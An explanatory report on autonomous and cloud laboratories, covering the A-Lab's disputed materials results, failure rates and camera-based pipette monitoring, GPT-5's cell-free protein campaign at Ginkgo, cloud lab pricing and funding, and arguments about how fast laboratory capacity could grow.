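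The gains from the nitrogen-filled A-Lab are less certain. It searched for solid battery materials that conduct lithium ions well. Fei and colleagues report that the success rate rose fourfold over the campaign, from one of the first 75 samples the AI proposed (1.33 percent) to four of the last 75 (5.33 percent). If the AI had learned nothing, there would still be an almost one in five chance that at least four of the five successes fell in the last 75. But the campaign was broad, trying 72 percent of the 171 possible pairs of 19 metals.

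The Precursor Genome may prove more valuable, although it wasn't a search for a better material. Walters and colleagues had the A-Lab heat every possible pair of 46 common ingredients, 1,035 pairs in all. They recorded the pairs that didn't react as well as those that did, which helps fill a gap in published recipes that makes it hard to train models on them. People first ground some of the ingredients by hand, and experts checked every analysis of the X-ray data.

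Other researchers can use the whole set. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), a first application, uses the data to predict the temperature at which a reaction begins. The robots could not recover 26 of the samples as powder and nine more had poor X-ray analyses, leaving 1,000 usable results. Better predictions of this kind could let chemists skip some syntheses that would fail, so they would run fewer experiments as well as faster ones.

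Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, sees a less measurable benefit. He told Scientific American that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest, while those who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions. This is plausible, but it supports short turnaround times rather than large numbers of samples.

Recursion is the hardest test of whether throughput leads to useful products. It has collected more than 50 petabytes of data, built maps of how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes, and taken several drug candidates into clinical trials. By mid-2026 none of its discoveries had become an approved medicine. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, says a company can respond to the industry's failure rate of about 90 percent by running many more experiments and accepting the same rate, or by building a better model of the disease. With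 the first approach, producing ten times as many medicines would require ten times as many candidates and funding for ten times as many trials.

The clinical results so far are mixed. In May 2025 Recursion dropped its most advanced candidate, REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit on brain scans. Another candidate, REC-4881, reduced the number and size of intestinal growths in people with an inherited disease by a median of 43 percent after 13 weeks, in a small trial without a control group. REC-994 came from a much smaller university screen that preceded the company's robots, so its failure is weak evidence about screening at today's scale. Candidates from the large screens will be a better test, but most are still in early trials or have not reached patients.

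## How reliable are autonomous laboratories and their results?

An autonomous laboratory can complete many experiments and still produce few usable results. A robot may jam, which visibly stops the work. A pipette may draw up half the intended liquid, so the work continues but the experiment is not the one planned. The software may also misread the measurement even when the equipment works correctly. Each kind of failure needs separate evidence, because a laboratory that rarely jams can still produce wrong conclusions.

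Jams and spoiled experiments both reduce the effective throughput:

effective throughput = nominal rate × uptime × valid share

The nominal rate is the number of samples a laboratory can process a day when everything is running. Uptime is the fraction of time it runs, and the valid share is the fraction of completed experiments that went as intended and gave a usable measurement. (A recipe that fails to make its target is still a valid experiment if the robot followed it correctly.) With a nominal rate of 100 samples a day, 70 percent uptime and a valid share of 90 percent, a laboratory has an effective throughput of 100 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 valid results a day. Raising uptime to 90 percent would increase this to 81, while eliminating every invalid result would increase it to 70. The figure of 63 assumes that the staff can tell which seven of the 70 daily results are invalid; if they can't,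 all 70 go into the data.

### Jams, spills and empty bottles

At Berkeley's A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient bottle can halt the work overnight. Scientific American reports that a graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem.

The best published record of such stoppages also comes from the A-Lab. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports an average exception rate of about 3.9 percent over a year and a half. An exception is any fault that interrupts a task. According to the paper's supplement, the rate covers 2,455 samples, and 89 percent of the exceptions were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The rest were communication faults between the machines and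 the main computer. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5 percent of the samples, or roughly a dozen. The exception rate generally fell as the team learned what could go wrong.

It isn't clear how often someone had to step in. The team tracks exceptions by task, and each sample goes through five tasks. If the 3.9 percent exception rate applies to each task, about 18 percent of samples run into at least one exception, and a laboratory handling 21 samples a day has about four interruptions daily. If it applies to each sample, there is less than one interruption a day. Uptime can't be calculated from either rate, because an overnight exception may take a minute to clear or may wait until morning.

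The 2,455 samples average about 4.5 a day, compared with 21 a day during the A-Lab's best-known campaign. This average doesn't measure uptime either, because the laboratory may have stood idle for upgrades or lack of work. RoboChem-Flex was busy for about 27 percent of its campaign, but that figure covers only one campaign on one machine. Nobody seems to have published long-run uptime for a self-driving laboratory.

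### Silent failures

A silent failure is a fault that spoils an experiment without the equipment reporting an error. In a self-driving laboratory, it can do more damage than a jam, because the software uses each result to choose the next experiment.

In the temperature search described earlier, for example, the reaction gave a 60 percent yield at 70 °C and 68 percent at 90 °C. Suppose the pipette delivers only half of one ingredient during the 90 °C run, and the measured yield is 34 percent instead. The model's prediction for 110 °C then drops from 56 percent to 28. No remaining temperature has an expected gain of even one point, so the laboratory stops and recommends 70 °C. A jam would have delayed the search, but this fault makes the chemist miss the better recipe, and the log shows a normal run.

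Large pipetting robots from Hamilton and Tecan, which cost $100,000 to $300,000, monitor the pressure in each pipette and can detect many such faults. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in academic laboratories, has no pressure sensor. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for the OT-2 in which a program checks the robot's instructions before a run and a webcam watches the pipette during it.

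The program looks for mistakes that don't stop the robot's code from running. For example, a test for a particular piece of DNA may include a control well with no DNA. If the robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, it may carry DNA across and ruin the comparison. Setty and colleagues wrote 22 rules against such mistakes and gave them, along with the robot's code, to five language models. They tested the models on 24 sets of instructions, 13 of which contained a planted mistake, and every model found all 13. The models also found a real mistake in two of the official tutorials that the team had assumed were correct. On the nine correct sets, they raised one to three false alarms with the rules and three to eight without them.

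That is a very good result for a check that takes under a minute. However, each planted mistake broke a rule the models had been given, so the test doesn't show how well they would catch mistakes that no rule covers.

### What the camera catches

For each transfer, the software uses a webcam to photograph the pipette tip four times: as it draws up liquid, travels, dispenses and leaves. A statistical model trained only on pictures of normal transfers then reconstructs the photographs, and the software treats the transfer as suspicious if the reconstruction is poor.

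On recorded transfers, the model caught 23 of 36 planted failures (64 percent). It caught five of six cases in which the pipette dispensed nothing, but only one of six air bubbles. It also flagged six of ten normal wells, so it flagged good transfers almost as often as bad ones. Most transfers in a working laboratory go right, and a monitor that stopped for over half of them would be useless. Ten wells are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, however, and a better threshold might help, since a failed transfer gets a higher score than a normal one about 80 percent of the time.

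Setty and colleagues therefore have this model pass doubtful wells to a larger AI model that can interpret images, and only the larger model can pause the robot. They tested the two models together on a working robot, with five runs for each fault and liquid. In a second mode, the larger model checked every well after the first six, which the system uses for calibration.

| Planted fault | Caught, doubtful wells checked | Caught, every well checked |
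|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Part of a red or yellow dose left in the tip | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Part of a dose of water left in the tip | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No red liquid drawn up | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Checking every well of a 96-well plate costs about $10, against $1.63 for checking only the doubtful ones. The failure with water is the most serious weakness, because many laboratory liquids are just as clear. A sharper camera would help a little, but Setty and colleagues think the real remedy is to view the plate from above and measure how much liquid arrived.

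The robot takes about 13 seconds to stop after a fault, so if it uses the same tip for several wells, it may spoil the next well before it stops. In the laboratory with seven bad results a day, a monitor that caught 60 percent of them would still let about three a day into the data.

### When to retry and when to call a person

Most current systems handle failures with fixed rules. When a task fails at the A-Lab, the station running it pauses until somebody intervenes, while the other stations carry on. Most faults have a recovery program that lists the steps to complete before the station restarts. For other faults, such as a broken crucible whose pieces have to be removed, somebody has to work out what to do.

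AEGIS likewise pauses the robot and notifies the operator. Setty and colleagues think software could eventually handle some faults on its own, by changing the tip, repeating a transfer or drawing from a fresh reservoir. A clogged tip or a knocked-over reservoir would still need a person, or a second robot with hands.

Retrying a command is dangerous when it is unclear whether the first attempt worked. If a pump adds acid and its confirmation message gets lost, a retry adds a second dose. Zhang and colleagues propose that every command carry a time limit, a rule for retrying, a definition of completion and an identifier that exposes duplicates. If the software's confidence is low or a sensor reading is out of date, the system would only take readings, request human input or fall back to a safe state. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested how well this works on real faults.

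Language-model agents can exercise more judgement. In Möller and colleagues' droplet campaign, the agent itself noticed that the program had recorded failed measurements as bad results, and corrected them. But agents can also introduce errors. Möller and colleagues note that the language model in Cooper's catalyst search made reasoning mistakes that people found only by inspecting its work.

### A battery team tries to close the loop

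The people who build these laboratories often find that the algorithm is the easy part. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to automate a search for flow battery solvents. Flow batteries store energy in dissolved molecules, and the team wanted solvents in which the charged molecules would survive for a long time. Air destroys these molecules, so every step had to exclude it. The best solvents were also the slowest to test, since the team had to wait for the molecules to decay.

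They went through four ways of measuring the decay:

- Electron paramagnetic resonance, which detects unpaired electrons, gave trustworthy results one sample at a time. An earlier study of 15 combinations had taken four months of instrument time.
- Nuclear magnetic resonance came with a robot that could handle 120 tubes. But each reading took three to five minutes, and fast-changing samples needed frequent readings, so the team struggled to follow more than ten at once. Software also had trouble interpreting the spectra.
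- Gas chromatography separates the products of the decay. The sampling needle pierced the seal on each vial and let air in, so the team had to keep preparing fresh vials, with 500 injections over 50 days.
- A plate reader, borrowed from biology, measures how fast the coloured solutions fade. It gives less chemical detail but reads hundreds of wells on one plate.

The team eventually chose the plate reader, after more problems. In the first tests, air seeped through the plastic film over the wells and bleached the solutions from the top down. The failure was silent because the instrument correctly measured a decay that the leak had caused. The team noticed it in the control wells and moved the work into a sealed box of nitrogen. There, some solvents dissolved the plastic plates, and condensation on the seals distorted the readings. A misaligned robot also once accidentally picked up the whole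 plate.

With two readers, the laboratory could handle 768 samples a week, but by then obtaining chemicals was the bottleneck. The study needed about 150 chemicals, and the team had to buy more than half of them, often from small suppliers, and remove the dissolved air from each by hand. The algorithm's acceleration factor over a well-designed random search was only 2 to 3, and it fell as the untested chemicals ran out. Robertson and colleagues were still finding promising solvents when they stopped, but each new one had become too expensive to find.

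They also warn that partial automation can create dull work, because a faster robot needs more refilling, cleaning and waste disposal. This is a single project in an awkward area of chemistry, and a laboratory that works with water in standard plates would avoid many of its problems.

### The A-Lab's 17 days

The best-known dispute about an autonomous laboratory's conclusions concerns the A-Lab's first big campaign. In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. People later helped make two more. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

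The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable. For each, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground the product. If less than half of it was the target, another algorithm proposed new recipes based on the reactions seen so far.

The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to identify what it had made. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. The strength of each reflection depends on the types and positions of the atoms. A neural network compared the measured pattern with those of possible compounds and identified the likely ones. A second program then used Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed mixture would produce and adjusts the details until it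 matches the measured one.

A good fit does not prove that the proposed mixture is right, because different crystals can give nearly the same pattern. The A-Lab also uses these identifications to choose later experiments. If two sets of ingredients seem to form the same intermediate compounds, the algorithm drops one of them on the assumption that both will give the same result. For some targets this reduces the number of possible experiments by up to 80 percent, but if the software has misidentified the intermediates, the algorithm may discard a recipe that would have worked.

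### The criticism

In March 2024 a group of chemists at Princeton and University College London, led by Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, published a compound-by-compound critique of the A-Lab's results, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They looked most closely at the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

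| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The compound is real but already in the literature | 3 |

The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, an oxide of calcium, iron and phosphorus. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team first submitted its paper.

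The A-Lab's problem with order is the same one that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME's predictions. One example is Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that people helped to make. The predicted structure has magnesium and nickel atoms in separate, regular positions, which would produce extra reflections, including one near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern doesn't have them. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix freely, and the size of the crystal's repeating unit changes steadily with the proportions, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, as one would expect from a random mixture in which a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel, a material that chemists have studied for years.

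X-rays sometimes can't show whether a material is new. The A-Lab reported a compound of lead, tin and antimony in which the tin and antimony atoms were supposed to be ordered. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered crystals give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with a disordered compound known since the 1980s plus some tin oxide. They argue that anyone claiming a new material has to rule out such explanations, using other instruments if necessary.

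Their own analysis had limits. They reconstructed the X-ray data from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive. They also accepted that chemists might still make many of the predicted ordered compounds with different recipes.

### The correction

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues answered formally in a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, saying they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had mistakenly been included in the training data for the platform's recipe-writing software, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They then re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. The new analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and was inconclusive for the other four.

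The corrected article therefore reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63 percent, with 17 targets not made. Its title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for many of the targets. AEGIS and a one-line summary that still accompanies the corrected article both repeat the old figure of 41 out of 58.

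The correction does not fully resolve the critics' objections. Szymanski and colleagues count a product as a success if it has the right composition and basic structure, even if its atoms are partly mixed instead of ordered. That standard is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a given compound without having seen a recipe for it, and 36 successes out of 57 is impressive on that test. But in many of these compounds, only the order of the atoms would have been new, so the campaign is very weak evidence that the A-Lab discovers materials.

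By the team's own count, four of the software's 40 successes were unsupported, a rough error rate of 10 percent. Leeman and colleagues would put it far higher. The experiments took 17 days, but correcting the published record took more than two years. Much of that was presumably journal procedure, but the re-analysis was manual, and a laboratory that makes hundreds of samples a week can't check all of them that way. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that future systems add electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to X-rays.

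### Are people any better?

People also mislabel tubes and misread X-ray patterns, so a robot's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. Nobody seems to have published a study in which people and a robot do the same long series of experiments and somebody independent counts the mistakes. There are no human figures to compare with the A-Lab's 3.9 percent or AEGIS's detection rates.

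There is some evidence that robots are more consistent. RAISE, the machine in the droplet campaign, measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. According to Möller and colleagues, it was about as accurate as the conventional method, and its repeated measurements varied by 20 to 62 percent less, depending on the surface. This consistency helps an optimiser, which has to tell small improvements from noise. But a machine with a badly calibrated pump can make the same error every time, so its repeated measurements can agree closely and still be wrong.

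The best protection against such errors is to repeat the work on different equipment, but autonomous laboratories rarely do this. Many are one of a kind, so a second laboratory would have to adapt the procedure to test the result. Even one machine can change from day to day. Setty and colleagues found that their camera model's scores doubled between two sessions on the same robot, probably because the lighting and camera had changed, so they recalibrate the model for every run. No other autonomous laboratory seems to have repeated any of the campaigns described so far.

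Robots could still help with replication, since people are often reluctant to repeat somebody else's experiment. In 2022 King and colleagues used the robot Eve to test 74 statements from the breast cancer literature about how drugs change the activity of genes. Two teams ran the experiments on two types of cancer cell. They found significant evidence that 43 of the results were repeatable under the same conditions, but only 22 held up when the team or the cells changed. Software had extracted the statements from papers, and some of the original experiments probably used different conditions, so the other 52 aren't necessarily wrong. But people presumably did most of the original work by hand, so the standard for robots to beat is not high.

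## What do cloud laboratories add, and how fast can capacity grow?

Most of the robots described so far work only for the people who built or bought them, whereas a cloud laboratory rents its machines to remote customers.

### Ordering an experiment

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, opened a public service called Ginkgo Cloud Lab on March 2, 2026. An order goes roughly like this:

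1. **Protocol.** The customer picks a standard service or describes an experiment in ordinary language. A biologist who wants to know whether the laboratory can make a new protein uploads a spreadsheet with its sequence of amino acids.
2. **Cost estimate.** Standard services have listed prices. For a customer's own protocol, an AI agent called EstiMate checks whether the laboratory's 70-odd instruments can do the work and quotes a price, according to Ginkgo Bioworks.
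3. **Translation into code.** Software turns the protocol into commands for each instrument and for the arms and tracks that carry plates between them.
4. **Queue.** The order waits for machines and ingredients.
5. **Execution.** Robots mix, incubate and measure the samples, and staff load the supplies.
6. **Data.** The biologist gets a yes or no for each protein, with images of the evidence.

Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* tells AI programs how to place such orders themselves, though somebody still has to pay at a checkout page. It includes these prices:

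| Service | Price | Longest turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a protein forms in a cell-free mixture | $39 per sample | 10 days |
| Try 24 conditions and recommend the best | $199 per sample | 11 days |
| Make and purify a protein | $149 per sample | 11 days |
| Test whether living *E. coli* make a protein | $79 per sample | 3 weeks |
| Set up a binding test for a new target | $1,399 per target | 4 weeks |

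Testing 24 conditions adds only a day, presumably because they run side by side. But a biologist who needs ten rounds, each depending on the last, could wait 100 days. Cell-free reactions at Ginkgo usually take about 20 hours, so most of the ten-day limit must be for other things, probably including making the DNA and waiting for a machine.

Emerald Cloud Lab, which was selling remote experiments years before Ginkgo Cloud Lab opened, works differently. According to Lab Manager, customers ship their samples to Emerald, design experiments in its software and follow progress online while Emerald's staff do the work with automated equipment. Customers subscribe to capacity instead of buying single tests. In Emerald's sample *Price Quote* from June 2020, a start-up pays $30,295 a month after discounts for up to two experiments at a time and 300 hours on the instruments, or about $100 an hour if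 it uses every hour.

### Busy machines and waiting customers

Remote access lets a student or a two-person company use equipment that only a large laboratory could afford. It can also keep that equipment busier. A $200,000 instrument that lasts five years costs $80 an hour if its owner runs it for 500 hours a year, and $8 an hour if many customers run it for 5,000.

Busy machines make people wait, however. If orders arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait for a single machine is

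wait = average job length × u / (1 − u)

where *u* is the fraction of the time that the machine is working. At 50 percent, a customer waits for the length of one job on average, and at 90 percent for the length of nine. Several identical machines sharing one queue shorten the wait, but the conflict remains. A laboratory that keeps its prices low by never letting a machine stand idle will tend to have a long turnaround time.

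Some delays remain even when customers can run experiments remotely. Bacteria still have to grow, which may be one reason the *E. coli* test takes longer than the cell-free one. Samples sent to Emerald have to survive shipping, which is hard for living tissue or for chemicals that break down in air. Unusual work also needs preparation, such as the four weeks required for a new binding target.

### The older cloud laboratories

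Emerald Cloud Lab's *Publish Faster & Cheaper with a Cloud Lab* reports 7,064 samples a year per scientist, against 2,220 in traditional laboratories, and one year per published paper instead of nearly two. Emerald supplies the study behind these numbers only on request, and some of the difference may arise because scientists who choose a cloud laboratory do more repetitive work than those who don't.

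Strateos, a Californian competitor, says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI copilots and cloud labs turbocharge research* that its cloud laboratory and an AI design system cut the experimental cycle of the university's protein engineers from eight days to six hours. But in April 2023 Strateos announced that it would focus on designing and installing private cloud laboratories, because drug companies wanted them on their own sites.

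Strateos had also run a remote-controlled laboratory in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly. About four years after it opened, Lilly sold most of it to a contract research company, which moved the automation to Oxford, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*. The move preserved existing machines but did not add new ones.

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh planned the first cloud laboratory owned by a university, using Emerald's system. Castellanos (2021) reported that the laboratory had a budget of $40 million, would have about 200 types of machine and would be completed by the summer of 2022. Visitors toured it in November 2023, more than a year after that date, but the university was still writing about its users in the future tense.

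Ginkgo also sells private laboratories. Novo used to buy Ginkgo's research services and is now buying its own autonomous laboratory, Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*. Ginkgo's public service was getting a handful of new inquiries a day in mid-2026, according to Scientific American. Large companies may well provide most of the demand for this equipment, and outsiders can't book time on a machine inside a drug company.

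### GPT-5 runs a campaign at Ginkgo

The best-documented case of an AI using a cloud laboratory is a six-month project by OpenAI and Ginkgo. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 looked for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the lysate, the fluid that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They then add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and an energy source. GPT-5 had to minimise the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein, a common test case because its brightness shows how much has formed.

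GPT-5 designed whole 384-well plates. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times each, and the remaining wells held controls and samples of known concentration. A checking program rejected designs that the machines could not carry out, so the team generated twice as many designs as it needed. Robots prepared and incubated the plates and measured their brightness, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

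| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no data, only its training |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, the benchmark paper, new DNA and better lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

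OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the six rounds at more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. In the preprint those are totals for the whole project, and the six rounds account for 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. (The table's mixtures add up to 28,008, a difference that the preprint does not explain.)

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram. The benchmark was a recipe that Olsen and colleagues at Northwestern University had published in August 2025, at $698 a gram, so the saving is 40 percent. The published figures also show roughly where the saving came from:

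| | Benchmark | GPT-5's cheapest recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | $144 | $79 |
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Total cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

About five-sixths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA than the benchmark, but the standard protocol set those amounts, not GPT-5. At the benchmark's yield, the new mixture would have cost about $535 per gram of protein, a saving of 23 percent. The rest of the saving per gram came from a 27 percent higher yield. Getting more protein from less lysate and DNA is an achievement, but Ginkgo's staff had improved both materials just before round 3, when the results jumped. GPT-5 also gained its new tools and the benchmark paper at that time. The gains are therefore hard to attribute, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous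 lab* points out.

The comparison also relies on Olsen's published yield instead of a new run of that recipe with Ginkgo's lysate. The record comes from tests that people did by hand in small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. In the robots' 384-well plates, the record recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, against roughly 0.25 for the benchmark. Another of GPT-5's recipes was nearly as cheap in tubes, at $430 a gram, and made 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, though its repeats varied widely.

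The project did not test any other search method against GPT-5, so it has no acceleration factor. *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis* notes that earlier machine-learning methods had found good mixtures for this process in relatively few rounds. Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins. Six were visible on a gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Ginkgo now sells an AI-improved mixture.

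People did a good deal of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the machines' protocols, made the lysate, and prepared and loaded the ingredients. In round 0, repeats of the same mixture sometimes varied by more than 40 percent, and staff reduced the typical variation to 17 percent by reformulating the stock solutions. The preprint credits eight people with loading and manual experiments and six with watching the laboratory remotely. GPT-5 made few mistakes, and only two of the 480 plates were badly flawed. On one, it had mixed up units, so every well contained only glucose and ribose. Yunxin Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American that GPT-5 also once tried to fit in so many ingredients that it set the amount of water below zero.

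The six rounds averaged a month each, although the reaction usually took only 20 hours. The last three rounds took about 20 days each. When other customers' work filled the laboratory, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone could have run so many experiments so quickly without an AI-driven laboratory, and they are probably right. But the time between rounds depended mostly on people, supplies and scheduling.

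### A common language for laboratories

The file format that GPT-5 used lists the permitted ingredients, volumes and controls for one experiment at one company. Emerald has its own programming language, so a scientist repeating a Ginkgo experiment there must rewrite it. For scientists to move experiments between laboratories without rewriting them, the laboratories would need to agree on at least three things: how a protocol describes each step, how a machine reports what it can do and whether it succeeded, and how to record the experimental conditions in the data.

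SiLA 2, an open standard, gives instruments from different makers a common way to describe their functions and accept commands. But a shared format doesn't ensure that a device reports its faults. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that some devices failed without sending any error, so the AI agent in charge could not tell failure from success.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is trying to set standards for hardware, software and data sharing. *Test Bed*, its call for proposals, asks for a network of "programmable cloud laboratories" that users can program remotely with their own workflows. If the standards work, a second laboratory could check a surprising result just by running the same file.

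### Money announced and laboratories running

That network is one of several large building programmes. Many belong to or support the Genesis Mission, a US government effort to connect AI models, automated laboratories and the national laboratories' data.

| Programme | Money | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | $47 million | Ribbon-cutting in December 2025 |
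| NSF programmable cloud laboratories | $380 million, plus over $20 million from the Astera Institute | Awards to 20 teams in 2026 |
| Eli Lilly and Nvidia | Up to $1 billion over five years | Announced |
| Periodic Labs, a materials start-up | $300 million raised in 2025 | Raised partly to build laboratories |
| Google DeepMind's materials laboratory in Britain | Not published | Announced in 2025, for opening in 2026 |
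| Novo's laboratory in Massachusetts | Not published | Ordered in 2026 |

These sums are a poor guide to how many experiments anyone can run. The Lilly figure is a maximum over five years, and an AI drug-discovery laboratory may spend much of it on computers. Even the opening of a laboratory shows only that the equipment exists, not how much work it can do. Lila Sciences already has a working laboratory, and says that it produced and optimised an experimental cancer therapy at about 1 percent of the cost of the leading effort. Scientific American points out that this is a company case study, not an independent benchmark. The case study also includes no throughput figure.

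The NSF programme has grown quickly. In 2025 NSF planned to spend up to $100 million and expected to make at most six awards. Its 2026 announcement works out at $19 million for each of 20 teams, well under half the price of the Pacific Northwest system. Not every award pays for a new laboratory. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*, says that the university will receive up to $20 million over four years for a facility that connects more than 80 instruments in two cloud laboratories. Connecting existing instruments may make them far more useful, but it adds fewer experiments than the headline figures suggest.

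Increasing the number of benches in a field tenfold would take 3.3 doublings. If each doubling took two years, roughly the time from Carnegie Mellon's plan to its tour, the expansion would take nearly seven years.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could make physical capacity of every kind grow much faster than this. At first, AI would tell each human worker what to do and reorganise whole firms. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. A laboratory could likewise have an AI guide inexperienced technicians through each step, without waiting for better robots.

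Once robots could do all physical work, they could also build factories that make more robots. Forethought estimates that the stock of robots would then double about once a year. One of its calculations starts from US manufacturers, which use about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value a year. If they produced only buildings and equipment, they could duplicate their own in about two years, and Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this. If the stock of robots doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years. The world's stock most recently took six years to double, and at that rate tenfold growth would take 20 years.

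The calculation treats a dollar of output as if it could become any machine. A factory that makes furniture can't switch to making the superconducting magnets in NMR instruments, so the slowest supplier could hold back everyone else. Before robots could expand laboratories without people, they would need to:

- handle the jobs that still defeat them, such as awkward powders and the repair of unfamiliar faults;
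- make the specialised parts of scientific instruments, including lasers, detectors and pumps;
- produce the chemicals, cells and animals that experiments use up. In Argonne's battery project, obtaining chemicals became the bottleneck once the robots worked well.

Bai and colleagues show AI's progress on a much earlier step, setting up equipment that people have bought. Their system uses GPT-6 Astra to build a virtual copy of a laboratory from photographs and documents, practise in it, and then refine its movements on the real robots. It built a virtual copy of RoboChem-Flex, including its 28 fluid channels, in about 90 minutes. In another laboratory, it moved a plate between machines to make quantum dots and measure them. It also detected that a stirring device lacked a vial holder, designed one, printed it in plastic and had a robot arm install it.

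That could remove a lot of engineering work, which often delays new automated laboratories. But people prepared the chemical solutions, approved the plans and helped decide how deep a needle should go. A mobile robot carried samples between workstations and through a whole building only in simulation. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system reduces the engineering time each new task needs.

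Laboratory capacity may be able to grow tenfold without self-reproducing robots, because laboratories are a small part of the economy. A thousand systems at the price of the one at Pacific Northwest would cost $47 billion, less than 2 percent of what US manufacturers produce in a year. A government or a few large companies could pay for that if they expected the results to be worth it. They would still have to wait for instrument makers to expand, and to find people to run the laboratories until robots can.

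## Can running experiments in parallel make up for slow ones?

Adding benches lets a laboratory run more experiments at once but doesn't make any of them finish sooner. Defenders of fast progress reply that running enough experiments at once can often replace running a long series of them in turn. For instance, the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement suggests ordering one engineered bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test, rather than ordering the drugs one by one.

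Many quick, unreliable tests can replace a slow, reliable one, as the supplement proposes, but only if their errors are independent. If each quick test is right 70 percent of the time, the majority result of 21 independent tests is right about 97 percent of the time. But if a drug damages human livers and spares mouse livers, 21 mouse studies will all miss the problem.

Amodei is open to the idea that AI could produce 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one. Both would speed up progress at least a hundredfold, but one year leaves time for very few rounds of slow experiments, compared with several in five to ten years.

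### Millions of tests in one tube

Parallel experiments work best when none of them depends on another's result. The most parallel method is pooling, which puts thousands or even billions of tests into one container so that nobody has to handle them separately.

*Unraveling the future of genomics* describes pooled genetic screens. To find out which genes help cancer cells survive a drug, biologists proceed roughly as follows:

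1. They make a library of guide RNAs, short molecules that each direct the gene-editing tool CRISPR to one gene.
2. They use viruses to deliver the library to a large population of cells, at a dose low enough that most edited cells receive only one guide.
3. They add the drug and let the cells grow.
4. They sequence the guides in the surviving cells and count them. If a guide has become rare, the cells probably needed the gene it switched off.

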